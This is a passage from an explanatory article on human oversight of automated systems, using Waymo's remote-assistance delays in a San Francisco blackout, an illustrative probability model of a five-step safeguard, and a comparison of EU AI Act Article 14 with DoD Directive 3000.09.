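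The real request rates are not public. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the companies Senator Markey questioned disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo matches each request only with agents trained for that type of request, so fewer than 70 may have been available for any one request.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also submitted on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

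Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved its cars, but SFMTA found at least four in which they moved driverless cars. The city admits that its records can't give a full picture, because staff were busy with the emergency and the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The city's reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service, so stopping new trips did not clear the streets quickly.

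Parts of the event had happened before, although Waymo presents it as a novel challenge. According to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline on 8 June 2025 without getting an effective response. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the December stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

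At most of the dark signals, the agents probably had little to add, because the cars already had a suitable rule and the agents' job was to confirm it. Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. A brief wait for confirmation does little harm when there are only a few cars, but when hundreds are in the same blackout, each check lengthens the queue for the others and can do more harm than good.

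Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of confirmation requests its cars send. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars context they had lacked. To monitor the load on its operators, it has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but a flood or a mobile network failure could produce a surge of different requests.

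The Commission asked the companies what had caused the stoppages and what they had done to prevent more. Waymo replied that the event raised no issue that the Commission's new rules needed to address. SFMTA asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with local agencies, and disclosure of where cars stop and for how long. Senator Markey's office announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, communication delays and reporting.

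### When every step has to succeed

In San Francisco, the cars noticed the uncertainty, the agents could judge the junction, and the software could accept their answers, but many of the answers came late. Since all five conditions have to hold, the safeguard's chance of success is a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Each p is the chance that a condition holds *given that the earlier ones do*. The figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

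| Condition | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| The operator knows something relevant | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| The operator can state it | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| The planner returns a better plan | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| All of this happens in time | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The safeguard works only about 27% of the time, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed. Raising the last step's success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the overall rate to 41%. Raising the first step's rate from 0.7 to 0.9 instead would increase it to 35%. To reach 90% overall with five equally reliable steps, each would need a success rate of about 98%.

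Improving one step may weaken another. If a more careful check raises the fourth figure from 0.9 to 0.98 but takes so long that the fifth falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the overall chance of success drops from 27% to 25%.

Multiplying success rates from separate studies can give the wrong answer, because those rates are usually averages over all cases. Suppose half of all unanticipated situations arise on quiet days, when each step succeeds 95% of the time, and half on chaotic days, when each succeeds 50% of the time. The average for each step is 72.5%, so multiplying the averages for five steps gives a 20% chance that all succeed. But all five succeed 77% of the time on quiet days and 3% on chaotic ones, so the true overall rate is 40%. It is higher because the successes tend to fall on the same days. A company that tests its operators on one isolated problem at a time will learn how the safeguard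 performs on quiet days, but not on chaotic ones.

### Plans that are safe while the operator thinks

When the operator doesn't fix a problem in time, the outcome depends on what the system does while it waits. A fallback that prevents harm in 80% of these cases would raise the chance of avoiding harm in the example from 27% to about 85%. A fallback can also raise the fifth probability by giving the operator more time to finish, such as half an hour instead of five minutes.

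The right fallback depends on the system. The bakery's van can wait in the yard, though the bread will be late. The simulated vehicles in the replanning experiments kept following the last approved plan and could swap tasks among themselves, which works unless the problem is in the approved plan. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so it might circle or return to base while it has enough fuel.

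Stopping is a poor fallback when the vehicle would be in a dangerous place or in somebody's way. Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the stable state that an automated vehicle should reach when it can't continue a trip. Bryant Walker Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that the definition needs a minimum standard that excludes pausing in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't. In his view, a vehicle that does this while waiting for remote help arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

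A fallback that is safe for one vehicle may also fail when many use it at once. Smith noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others. To clear the jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. He also suggests that sorting and assigning requests poorly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would.

A remote operator also cannot always end the fallback quickly. In early 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a local police officer got in and drove the car out of the way.

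Something also has to trigger the fallback. Waymo's cars waited because their software had registered uncertainty. The bakery's planner registers no uncertainty about its route along the High Street, so nothing triggers it to hold the van back. Designers can make waiting the default by requiring approval for every plan, but then the van stays in the yard whenever the operator oversleeps. An opponent may also exploit a predictable fallback. If a convoy halts whenever it loses radio contact, an opponent can easily stop it by jamming the radio.

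### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The high-risk duties will now apply from December 2027. They would cover, for example, software that dispatches ambulances or sets priorities for dispatching them, but not an ordinary bakery's route planner. The Act excludes systems that serve purely military purposes.

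The article mainly addresses the first condition. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system in a safe state. The article doesn't require a planner to accept a new constraint or return a better plan, so a dispatch system with a clear display and a stop button could comply even if the dispatcher had no way to enter a bridge closure.

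US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not military planning software in general. Its 2023 edition requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The directive also calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.

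It deals with time more directly than Article 14 does. A weapon has to complete an engagement within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it has to end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

| Condition | Article 14 | Directive 3000.09 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices | Directly | Partly, through understandable displays and feedback |
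| The operator knows something relevant | Not directly | Not directly |
| The operator can state it | Only as an override or a stop | Partly, through controls and requests for further input |
| The planner returns a better plan | No | Partly, through tests against adaptive adversaries |
| All of this happens in time | Partly, through a stop that leads to a safe state | Partly, through limits on each engagement |

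Neither text sets a maximum response time or a minimum ratio of operators to systems. The plans San Francisco requested would come closer to covering the fifth condition under load, because companies would have to test them in joint exercises and update them as their fleets grow.
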